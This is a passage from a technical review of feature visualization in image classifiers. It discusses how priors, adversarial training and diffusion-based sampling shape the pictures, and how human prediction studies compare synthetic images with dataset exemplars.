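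Crawford and colleagues also tried flipping, cropping, slightly rotating and recoloring the attacked images. This restored the correct answer for about 86% of attacks built to fool only one network, but 95% of ordinary attacks still worked. The network had trained with the same kinds of changes, which probably helped. Transformation robustness, the prior that shifts and rotates an image during the search, makes similar changes. It may remove a network's quirks but keep useful patterns that people can't see. If so, it distorts the picture less than the formal argument suggests.

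Late-layer metamers seem to consist largely of quirks of individual networks. Other networks mostly failed to recognize late metamers made from a standard classifier, and across many networks and stages, people tended to recognize the same metamers that other networks did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers optimized for several networks at once, by switching between them every few steps, can look natural and recognizable even for late layers.

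Comparing a network with retrained copies can therefore show whether a response is an accident of one training run. Whether such an accident matters depends on the purpose. A researcher studying what image recognition requires can ignore a response that only one network has, but an engineer who has to vouch for that network cannot, because it is the one in use.

### Networks trained to resist adversarial changes

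Adversarial training makes it possible to get legible pictures without adding a prior to the search. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error L small. Adversarial training minimizes

E[max_{δ∈Δ} L_θ(x + δ, y)]

so the network has to give the right answer even after the most harmful change δ from a set Δ of small changes.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, visualized units in the layer before the output of adversarially trained networks. Gradient ascent without a regularizer produced recognizable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. Each unit produced the same kind of pattern whether the search started from noise or from a photograph. The pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. In standard networks, the same procedure produced images that looked meaningless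 or barely differed from the starting point.

Engstrom and colleagues present these pictures as based fully on the network, with no bias added by the search. But their method also has a prior, which training builds into the network's weights. They chose Δ to contain changes that don't affect human judgments, and they describe adversarial training as a way to impose a "human prior" on what the network learns.

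Adversarial training produces a different network, one that is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs and probably packs its features less tightly. Gorton and Lewis found that it reduced superposition in toy networks, where they could measure superposition exactly. Their evidence was indirect for ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. At the same level of sparsity, SAEs approximated the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of standard versions. A picture of a unit in a robust network is therefore good evidence about that network but doubtful evidence about a standard network of the same design, which may have no matching unit.

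In experiments by Feather and colleagues, adversarial training also made a network's metamers easier for people to recognize, and it helped more than adding a smoothness penalty when generating a standard network's metamers. Other networks recognized the new metamers better too, which suggests that the training had removed some of the network's quirks. Metamers generated from late layers still weren't fully recognizable. It isn't clear that robustness itself caused the improvement, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers.

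A legible picture from a robust network can also contain features that people don't see. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training photographs to match the activations of an adversarially trained network, hoping to keep only robust features. The rebuilt images look like the objects named by their labels. When Crawford and colleagues trained a standard network on such images, it classified only 2.0% of attacked photographs correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They conclude that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features and that the new network had learned to use them.

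Robust networks show that legible pictures can be faithful. Offert and Bell set retraining aside, however, because thousands of standard networks are already in use and companies have little incentive to replace them. Adversarial training is a real option for someone who can still choose which network to deploy, though whether the resulting pictures help people predict a unit's responses is a separate question. Those pictures do not explain a network that already exists, because retraining produces a different network.

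### Which inputs the claim is about

People who accept all these results can still disagree about which picture is better evidence. A claim such as "this unit responds to peppers" is incomplete without a set of inputs, D, for which it should hold. An image of static can't refute the claim if D contains only ordinary photographs of produce. But if D contains any image a stranger might upload, static that activates the unit more than any pepper does is a serious counterexample.

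Using a prior amounts to choosing D before the search begins, often without stating the choice. A limit on pixel changes is at least easy to state. With a trained generator, D is the set of images the generator can produce, which nobody can list.

Restricting D to ordinary photographs does not establish that legible pictures are better evidence, either. The experiments with mislabeled images show that patterns too faint for people to notice can be predictive in ordinary photographs, so the visible pepper may not be what activates the unit. An unregularized image can't show how much these patterns contribute, because it makes them far stronger than they are in any photograph. To find out, researchers would have to remove the faint patterns from photographs of peppers while keeping the peppers visible, then measure how far the activation falls.

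## How much of a picture comes from the prior

Zhou and colleagues introduced a sampling method based on a formula in which the prior and the unit are separate factors. They use it to compare photographs, optimized images and generated samples as different ways of approximating one distribution of images.

### The distribution closest to natural images

Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and suppose we want a set of images whose average activation is m. Many distributions have that average. Zhou and colleagues choose the one that departs least from p, because they expect people to find natural-looking images easier to interpret. They measure the departure of a distribution q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

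KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)]

which is zero when q and p are identical and grows as q favors images that are rare under p. The distribution with the smallest divergence is

q_β(x) = p(x)exp(βs(x))/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how much the unit's response counts. The proof is short. Putting the formula for q_β into the divergence gives, for any q,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β·(average of s under q) − log Z

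The last two terms are the same for every distribution with average activation m. The first term is never negative and is zero only when q = q_β. Raising β raises the average activation, so one can find the β that gives the desired m by trial and error.

### Four invented images

Suppose that only four images exist and that the unit responds to them as follows.

| Image | Probability p | Activation s | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 1 |
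|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo | 0.90 | 0 | 74.8% | 22.7% |
| Close-up | 0.09 | 2 | 20.3% | 16.8% |
| Drawing | 0.0099 | 3 | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| Noise pattern | 0.0001 | 10 | 1.2% | 55.5% |

At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the noise pattern's weight by e⁵, or about 148, which still leaves it rare. At β = 1, the factor is about 22,000, and the noise pattern makes up about 56% of the total.

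A researcher who draws 100 random images from p can expect about 90 ordinary photos, 9 close-ups and 1 drawing. The chance of getting even one noise pattern is about 1%. The top result will be the drawing about 62% of the time and a close-up nearly all the rest of the time, whereas an unconstrained search always returns the noise pattern.

A search with a regularizer maximizes s(x) + λ log p(x). At λ = 1 it returns the noise pattern, and at λ = 2 it returns the ordinary photo, which doesn't activate the unit. The switch happens near λ = 1.1. The search doesn't return the close-up or the drawing at any λ, although a sampler at β = 0.5 would return one of them almost a quarter of the time.

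### What selection and single images miss

Zhou and colleagues treat dataset exemplars as a hard selection, which keeps images whose activation is above some cutoff and discards the rest. When high activations are rare, most of the images kept are only just above the cutoff. In the example, a cutoff of 1.9 leaves a set that is 90% close-ups. A small change in the cutoff can also change the set sharply, since raising it to 2.1 removes every close-up and leaves 99% drawings. Under q_β, the share of each kind of image changes smoothly with β instead.

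They also prove that, at the same average activation, q_β is at least as close to p as the hard selection is, which they count as an advantage in interpretability. The example makes that debatable. The selection with a cutoff of 1.9 has an average activation of 2.1. q_β reaches the same average at β ≈ 0.78, with about half the divergence from p (1.13 against 2.30). But 54% of its images are ordinary photos that leave the unit inactive, and 14% are noise patterns whose high activations offset them in the average. Most people would learn more from the selected close-ups, even though that set is further from p.

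A single optimized image may be unrepresentative, because the most probable point of a distribution can be unlike almost everything drawn from it. Take 100 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The most probable list is all zeros, but a typical list is about 10 away from it, and fewer than one in a million are within 5. Images have far more than 100 dimensions. A regularizer is also only a rough approximation of p and introduces its own artifacts, such as the excessive smoothness that a total variation penalty produces.

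### What the formula leaves to the prior

For any two images a and b, the formula for q_β implies

log[q_β(a)/q_β(b)] = log[p(a)/p(b)] + β[s(a) − s(b)]

The first term on the right comes from the prior and the second from the unit. If both images activate the unit equally, the second term is zero and the prior alone determines how often each appears.

Suppose that a unit responds to birds and ignores branches, and that 70% of bird photographs include a branch. Then 70% of the bird images sampled from q_β will include one too, however large β is. Even a perfect sampler would reproduce the correlations in the photographs, which optimization is meant to remove. The sampler's main advantage over a dataset is that it can supply images with activations so high that they are rare in any collection.

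The result also depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the noise pattern in the example were a hundred times rarer, its share at β = 1 would fall from about 56% to 1.2%. A collection of a million photographs would contain such an image about once, so a generator's estimate of how common it is will be a guess. If that estimate is zero, the image won't appear at any β.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can favor plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses. At β = 0.5, there is a 95% chance that none of four samples shows the noise pattern, even though the unit responds to it far more strongly than to anything else. Whether that matters depends on which inputs the claim about the unit is meant to cover.

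### Sampling with a diffusion model

Nobody can list every image with its probability, so Zhou and colleagues sample with a diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise from photographs. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Their method, EnergyDPS (energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling), adds a push toward higher activation at each step:

1. From the current noisy image xᵢ, the diffusion model predicts the finished image x̂₀.
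2. The sampler takes an ordinary denoising step toward x̂₀ and adds a little fresh noise, which gives x′.
3. The network under study processes x̂₀, and backpropagation finds how changes to xᵢ would alter the activation s(x̂₀).
4. The sampler moves x′ in the direction that raises the activation, so that xᵢ₋₁ = x′ + ζᵢβ∇s(x̂₀), where ζᵢ is a step size.

The same diffusion model works for every unit without further training, which matters for an SAE with thousands of features. The sampler switches off the push whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap, a rule that the formula for q_β does not include.

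Zhou and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this procedure samples from q_β exactly. The ideal version needs a correction at each noise level that nobody can compute in general, so the push in step 4 approximates it. Studies of the sampler they adapted suggest that such approximations can affect the results. In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used that sampler to restore detail to shrunken photographs. Its results varied much less than those of a diffusion model trained for the task, and they concluded that it behaves more like a search for one best image than like a sampler.

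Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, traced these samplers' errors to the intermediate steps of sampling. They found that a sampler can produce different kinds of image in the wrong proportions, images that are likely under the prior but don't fit the measurement, or images that fit the measurement but have no support in the prior. These errors can occur even in simple problems if the prior contains several distinct kinds of image, as any collection of photographs does.

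Neither team tested EnergyDPS. If it has the same faults, four images may look alike because the sampler produces little variety, rather than because the unit has a narrow preference.

### How clear the images look to raters

Zhou and colleagues tried EnergyDPS on 100 features of DINOv3, chosen from a transcoder (a variant of an SAE) that they trained on one intermediate layer. They compared it with MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave in the image, and with DiffExplainer, a text-guided method from *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024). They tuned all three methods to produce images that activated each feature about as strongly as its top four ImageNet photographs did.

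Four people and two AI models each saw four images at a time in a grid, without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and scored how clearly the images showed it, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (a very clear one). These are the reported average scores:

| Method | Four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
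| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, though by very different margins. One person gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02. (The four people's separate scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, which doesn't quite match the reported means.)

The reported ratings don't cover dataset exemplars, so they can't show whether EnergyDPS improves on photographs. They also measure how clear the pictures are rather than whether they lead to correct predictions. Four sharp pictures of wings would deserve a 4 on this scale even if the feature responded only to feather texture, and a diffusion model trained on photographs is good at drawing sharp wings.

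The prior can't account for all of the clarity, however. When Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS on 100 random neurons and 100 random SAE features, GPT-5.4 gave the neurons an average score of 2.24 and the features 2.90. The diffusion model was the same for both, so the difference must come from the units or from how well the sampler works on them.

Samples across a range of activations can reveal more about a feature. For one feature, weakly activating samples show green surfaces and painted lines, like a sports court, and strongly activating ones show a tennis ball. But the diffusion model has presumably learned that balls and courts go together, so the court could also come from the prior. Testing the feature on photographs of empty courts would show whether it responds to courts themselves.

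### Language as a second prior

DiffExplainer searches for a prompt instead of an image. A text-to-image model normally converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. DiffExplainer leaves some of these lists free and adjusts them by gradient steps until the model's images activate the unit. It uses new random noise at every step, so the prompt has to work for many images. The resulting lists need not correspond to any words.

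*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), a later method from much the same team, uses real words. The language model BERT fills in blanks in a sentence, and the image generator Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence. The gradient passes back from the classifier, through the image and the sentence, to a set of adjustable numbers that influence which words BERT fills in.

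DEXTER was tested on 30 ImageNet classes, half of which the classifier recognizes partly by incidental cues such as the background. About 75% of the images generated from its prompts activated the intended class, compared with 65% when the prompt was just the class name. For the classes with incidental cues, the figures were 63% and 43%. DEXTER's prompts evidently described cues that the class name leaves out.

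Zhou and colleagues object that these methods can produce only images that some prompt can elicit, and that many features have no good description in words. Their proof follows from the identity for the KL divergence. If q is a distribution that a prompt can produce and its average activation is at least m, then

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

and the last term is the cost of being limited to prompts. The inequality would hold for any restriction on q, so it doesn't show that the cost of language is large. *DiG-IN* (2023) makes a simpler version of the objection. When researchers want to know what a neuron responds to, they don't yet have a text description, and finding one is as hard as the original task. DiG-IN therefore lets the classifier guide the image generator directly, by adjusting the starting noise as well as the input derived from text.

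The evidence on internal features is mixed. For a feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer reached 16.5 on it, so a prompt without real words could activate the feature. DiffExplainer's low clarity scores may not be due to language either, because it differed from EnergyDPS in both its use of text and its image prior. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

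Carnemolla and colleagues asked 100 online participants to compare generated images with the regions of photographs that a classifier had used. Participants more often saw a match in meaning or context for DEXTER's images, and in shape, texture or color for DiffExplainer's. This is consistent with DEXTER's use of real words pulling its images toward things that have names, though the methods differ in other ways too.

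Pennisi and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that text widens the search. They compared DiffExplainer with the 2016 method that uses a trained generator, on the same output units of CaffeNet. For "bee", the older method produced images of bees and DiffExplainer produced images of flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer produced dogs, snow and trees, but no sled. They conclude that the older generator could only reproduce its training data, so its images didn't show the classifier's reliance on context.

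Both arguments can be right. A text-to-image model can draw many things that a generator trained on ImageNet can't, but a search over prompts reaches fewer images than a search that adjusts the image directly. The flower picture is useful whichever prior produced it, because if it strongly activates "bee", the classifier can give a high score for "bee" without a bee in the image. Pennisi and colleagues compared the pictures by eye and did not measure how often photographs of flowers without bees also strongly activate "bee".

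### Changing the prior and keeping the unit

The comparison of bees and flowers is an informal version of a more general check, in which a researcher keeps the unit fixed and changes the prior. Any resulting difference in the picture can't be due to the unit alone. The brown curve and the bird that Wang and Ponce obtained from one recording site in a monkey's brain show how much the picture can change.

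Zhou and colleagues ran EnergyDPS with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. They report that one automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another barely changed (from 6.78 to 6.74), and conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. But these scores only measure how good the images look. To estimate the prior's share, one would need to know whether the feature for wings still produced wings or produced faces with wing-like hair.

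Another check is to compare guided images with unguided images from the same diffusion model. For one feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 images at each of three guidance strengths. As the feature's average activation rose from 6.2 to 16.2, a standard measure of distance from the unguided images rose from 29.7 to 64.7. By the same measure, two sets of unguided images differed by only 0.3. The feature therefore had a large effect on the images as a whole, though we can't tell from this measure which details it affected.

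Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether DEXTER's language prior biases its results by starting the search with misleading words, such as "lion" when the target was "tiger". DEXTER still found features relevant to the intended class, which shows that the starting words don't determine the outcome. The test didn't cover the larger part of the prior, because every run used the same BERT and Stable Diffusion models. The starting point may matter more in other methods. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) starts its search from an image that researchers have already steered toward the feature, so assumptions can enter through that image even if the formula being maximized doesn't contain them.

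The most revealing experiment is one that Zhou and colleagues ran for another purpose. They added a second goal to EnergyDPS, a match between the image and a fixed description of a great white shark, as scored by CLIP. The target distribution became

q(x) ∝ p(x)exp(βs(x) + ηf(x))

where f is the match and η is its weight. Across four images, the match rose from 4.2 to 40.8, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. What the images showed changed markedly. Zhou and colleagues take this as a warning against mixing outside goals into the explanation of a feature. But p(x)exp(ηf(x)) is itself just another prior, one that favors sharks, so the experiment also amounts to changing the prior and keeping the unit. The network responded about equally to images of very different things. They may all contain some detail that the feature responds to, but someone who saw only one of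 them could easily name the wrong thing.

For a fuller test, a researcher could generate images of the same feature with several priors, note where they differ, then edit each image and measure the activation again. For the tennis feature, the researcher could cover the ball with plain green, then restore it and replace the court with a blank background. If only covering the ball lowers the activation, the court probably came from the prior.

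## Which pictures help people predict what a unit does

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict its response to an image they haven't seen. This is a harder test of a picture than the clarity ratings for diffusion-made images, because a clear picture can still lead to a wrong prediction. Researchers in Tübingen began testing people this way in 2020, and most of the evidence comes from experiments they published between then and 2024, mostly on networks that are now old. Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried newer pictures and units, and has found a fault in the design of the original experiments.

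### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which one activated a channel of InceptionV1 more strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Nine reference images on one side of the screen showed what activated the channel most, and nine on the other side showed what activated it least. The references were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, including its diversity term. People also rated their confidence and learned after each answer whether they were right.

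The task was easy by design. Out of 50,000 photographs, the stronger one came from the 110 that activated the channel most, and the weaker one came from the 20 that activated it least. The scores therefore estimate the most that such references can help.

The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with this type of network, and covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants and 80 channels, and varied the number of references. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the test online with fewer channels and many more people. These are the percentages of correct answers, with a margin of two standard errors:

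| Experiment | People | Synthetic references | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, nine strong and nine weak references | 10 | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, nine strong and nine weak references | 23 | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, one strong reference | 23 | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online, nine strong and nine weak references | 130 per kind | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

(The abstract of the original paper gives 65% instead of 64% for a single synthetic reference.) People in the first experiment did little better than guessing when they had no references. Synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more every time. In the first experiment, people were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

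The size of the lead over synthetic images is less certain. With nine reference images of each sort, it was 10 percentage points in the first experiment and 19 in both later ones, mainly because the scores for synthetic images fell. It is hard to say why they fell, because the channels and participants also changed. The often-quoted 82% is the highest of the three scores for synthetic images.

Photographs weren't more helpful than synthetic images for every channel. For one channel, only four of the ten people in the first experiment answered correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with photographs. For another channel, the numbers were reversed. Borowski and colleagues thought the difficult sets of reference images were too varied for people to see what the images had in common.

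The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the search once the activations matched, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

### Experts, lay people and hand-picked channels

The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = .44, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 44% of the time). Both groups did better with photographs. The researchers described the strongly activating images to the lay participants as a computer program's "favorite images".

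So people don't need to know about neural networks to do this task. It is much less clear whether expertise helps, because a moderate advantage could go undetected in groups of 10 and 13. "Expert" meant someone familiar with convolutional networks, and not all of the experts had used feature visualizations. Radiologists, by contrast, train largely by reading the same kind of image they later interpret. Lay participants in particular said that the feedback after each answer helped them learn new strategies, so practice at the task may matter more than knowledge of networks.

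Borowski and colleagues also checked whether published visualizations give too favorable an impression because researchers choose attractive examples. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were chosen because they looked especially interpretable, and most of these came from the appendix of *Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on them than on random channels. The difference was not significant for synthetic images (p = .18) or photographs (p = .59) separately, but it was for the two combined (p = .035). Choosing examples this way probably has some effect, though apparently a small one.

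Participants varied far more in how intuitive they found the synthetic images as explanations of photographs that activated the same channel. Their average rating was neutral, and some called the synthetic images exhausting to understand. However, the three channels in this part were also hand-picked.

### Covering part of a photograph

When people choose between two photographs, someone who thinks that a bird unit detects branches will still choose the right one if it shows a bird on a branch. The test is therefore unlikely to reveal the supposed advantage of synthetic images, which is that they separate causes from correlates.

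Zimmermann and colleagues therefore used two copies of the same photograph. A plain square covered a different part of each copy, and people had to say which copy activated the channel more. The researchers tried every position for the square and kept the two that left the activation highest and lowest. Anyone who makes the mistake about branches should pick the wrong copy if one square covers the bird and the other covers the branch.

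The experiment covered 18 channels of InceptionV1. Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different kind of reference:

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs, a mix of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

The body of the paper gives 67% for synthetic images. The mix contained five photographs and four synthetic images. The blurred photographs were sharp only in the patch that mattered most to the channel. People did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, but the results for the different kinds did not differ significantly.

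Synthetic images gave people no detectable advantage in finding causes. They may still isolate the cause in a form that people can't read, but that doesn't help a researcher who has to interpret the picture. Photographs did better than synthetic images in the first task but not in this one, probably because overall resemblance to the references helps someone choose between two different photographs but not between two copies of the same photograph. Showing a mix of both kinds, a common way to present a unit, worked no better than showing either kind alone.

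However, the test could easily have missed small differences. The references raised scores by only 6 to 8 points in total, so any difference between kinds of reference was likely to be small. Simple rules that use no references did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct about 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

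The squares were also large, with sides 40% as long as the image's, so each covered about 16% of the picture. A square that size will often hide both an eye and much of the face around it, and synthetic images are supposed to let people tell such things apart. The results are evidence against a large benefit from synthetic images, but a benefit in finer distinctions could have gone unnoticed.

Newer synthetic images, including MACO's, have done better on this task. But *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists no condition in the MACO test that used photographs as references, so the test can't show whether MACO's images are better than exemplars. Görgün and colleagues followed the same protocol in a second user study and report that VITAL did best.

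### Nine networks

InceptionV1 might have been a special case, since researchers developed the older synthesis method largely on that network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) again used the choice between two photographs, this time to test nine networks ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two had learned from 400 million images with text, instead of about a million labeled photographs.

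More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 passed checks for attention and understanding. In the main experiment, about 30 people judged each unit. With photographs as references, they were right about 80% of the time for every network. Units were no easier to predict in larger networks or those trained on larger datasets, and were slightly harder to predict in the newest designs than in InceptionV1.

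The researchers tested synthetic images on seven of the nine networks, and photographs were more helpful for all seven. They left out the two vision transformers because they had no synthesis method they trusted for those networks.

One of the seven networks was an adversarially trained version of ResNet-50. Synthesis gives more recognizable pictures for such networks, and these seem to help people predict responses. With synthetic images, people did substantially better on this network than on the ordinary ResNet-50, and significantly better than on any other network except InceptionV1. Photographs still helped far more than synthetic images did.

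Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the synthesis to each network by searching for the strongest diversity term that still let the images activate the unit at least as much as any photograph did. This method treats all the networks alike, but it may have made the images worse. Borowski and colleagues had already suspected that the diversity term made some of their synthetic images harder to read.

People's confident answers were right more often than their hesitant ones for almost every network when they saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic images. A researcher's confidence in a label based on synthetic images is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

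### Less extreme photographs

In all the tests so far, people chose between photographs from the very top and the very bottom of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice harder in tests of two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on images with text. They kept the same references but took the new photographs from less extreme points, beginning with the 99th percentile of activation. A photograph at that percentile activates the unit more than 99% of the dataset does, but in a dataset of about 1.28 million photographs, nearly 13,000 activate it more.

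Scores fell sharply with both kinds of reference, and with synthetic images they were close to chance, so the researchers used only photographs for the harder versions at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Scores with photographs dropped further there.

A unit might respond to one thing when it is most active and to something unrelated when it is less active, which would make the harder task unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a smooth distribution with a single peak. But they show this for 15 units of InceptionV1, not for the two networks in the harder task, and a smooth distribution doesn't prove that a unit responds to the same thing at every level of activation. The SAE feature for Arabic script, for example, responded mostly to other text when it was barely active.

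Whichever explanation is right, people who have seen only a unit's most extreme images can predict other extreme cases fairly well but are much worse at predicting the rest. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict elsewhere, so a high score on extreme cases doesn't guarantee that a label holds more widely.

### A program that takes the test

These experiments are expensive. The nine-network study cost about $12,000 and covered a tiny fraction of the units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares images.

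The program uses DreamSim, a network that other researchers had trained to imitate people's judgments of how similar two images look. Let E⁺ be the strong references, E⁻ the weak ones, and m(q, E) the average similarity between a new photograph q and a set of references E. The program computes

Δ(q) = m(q, E⁺) − m(q, E⁻)

for both new photographs. If q⁺ is the photograph that really activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

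σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α controls how confident the program is. The unit's score is the average over 20 pairs of photographs. The researchers set α, the only number they fitted, using 5% of the units with human scores.

The program's scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores, and noise in the human scores would have limited even a perfect method to about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to choose the untested units in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that should be easiest and hardest, and tested 236 new participants on them. As predicted, people did best on the easy units, worse on random ones and worst on the hard ones.

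Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1 scored highest, so much of what researchers know about visualizing units comes from an unusually easy network. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). Most of the difference between networks came from the hardest units, and in some networks a sizable group of units scored little better than guessing.

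The program matches people's scores about as closely as the noise allows, even though it only measures whether images look alike and has no information about how a unit works or hypothesis about what it detects. The task therefore doesn't require reasoning about features, though people may well do so. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to color. As with the random directions in BERT, top examples that look alike are weak evidence that a network has learned anything meaningful.

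### Right answers by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that people could pass the photograph task without understanding what activates a unit. If the weak references all show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, participants can infer that the other is the right answer. Several participants in the first experiment had described doing something like this.

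To measure the effect, they replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These give almost no information about what activates the unit, so people should have been right about 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, both significantly above 50%. In the nine-network study, people had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the vision transformer, so ResNet-50 had seemed slightly easier to interpret. But the vision transformer's score is further above its new baseline, by about 26 percentage points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

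Elimination therefore inflates the scores and makes comparisons between networks unreliable. It can't fully explain why people scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images, because photographs also led to higher scores when people saw one strong reference and no weak ones (73% against 64%). It may have widened the gap in the other arrangements, if weak photographs are easier to recognize than weak synthetic images. The occlusion test doesn't have this problem because it used no weak references.

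### Photographs as test questions

In all the experiments that compared synthetic images with exemplars, people had to make predictions about photographs, which may favor photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations of networks mainly concern natural inputs. They add that supporters of synthetic images often consider it an advantage that these images aren't tied to natural ones, because this should help people see more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, it should also have helped people make predictions about photographs, but it didn't.

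This is a good reply for claims about ordinary photographs. But the reference and test photographs also came from the same dataset and the same end of the ranking, so they shared whatever accompanies the feature in that dataset, including the branches under the birds. In BERT, the top examples of one direction suggested different concepts in different text collections. Exemplars might have less of an advantage if people had to predict responses to photographs from another collection.

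These experiments provide almost no evidence about which pictures help people predict responses to inputs unlike anything in the dataset. Participants never had to predict a response to static, an adversarial example or a drawing, and they never saw unregularized visualizations as references. Exemplars helped people more, but only in predicting the kind of responses that exemplars are best suited to show.

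### Newer pictures and newer units

Exemplars have outperformed only one family of synthetic images. The method from *Feature Visualization* uses a fairly light prior, and Borowski and colleagues say that other methods could give different results. A trained generator might help people more, because its images are easier to recognize, or it might mislead them more, by adding a bird when a curve alone would activate the unit. The results so far don't show which is true. MACO's gains in the occlusion test suggest that the weak results for older synthetic images don't apply to all synthetic images.

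The early experiments also used single channels, many of which are polysemantic. Nine photographs can show cats and cars separately, while a synthetic image may blend them into something unrecognizable. Synthetic images might therefore do relatively better on SAE features, if each feature responds to only one thing. None of these studies compared the two kinds of picture on SAE features. In an exploratory analysis, Zimmermann and colleagues ran their program on two types of SAE and found no systematic difference in score between the features and the original units.

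Colin and colleagues tested people on SAE features from six vision transformers, and replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the most active spot, the typical click scored between 71 and 86, depending on the network. People can evidently learn to locate many SAE features, but the features in the study were among the most important for classifying particular photographs, so the result may not hold for the rest.

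Confidence was again a poor guide to performance. People were most confident describing features of DINOv2, yet that network had the lowest click score and the least agreement between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

This study doesn't show which kind of picture helped, because every participant saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps of the active regions together. A study could compare the MACO image with the photographs by showing some participants only the former and others only the latter.

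*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used a task that comes closer to predicting a feature's full behavior. People saw five top images for an SAE feature, with scores showing how active it was in each patch. They then filled in the scores for all 16 patches of ten new images, half of them chosen at random. To do well, they also had to know where the feature was inactive. Choosing between two extreme photographs hardly tests this. The study began with 21 participants and covered only two features, for bare branches and water, so it is more useful as a model for larger experiments than as evidence about SAE features in general.

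## What a most-activating image can and cannot show

The results of prediction experiments depend partly on the participants, and more skilled participants might learn more from the same images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used methods that don't depend on the viewer's skill. They measured whether a network processes a synthesized image the way it processes photographs, and proved limits on what anyone could infer about a unit from the images that activate it most and least.

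### Comparing activations layer by layer

Researchers generally use feature visualization to explain how networks process ordinary images. If it works, an image synthesized for a classifier's "airplane" output should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of airplanes do. Output units suit this test because each one stands for a named class, so researchers know what it should respond to.

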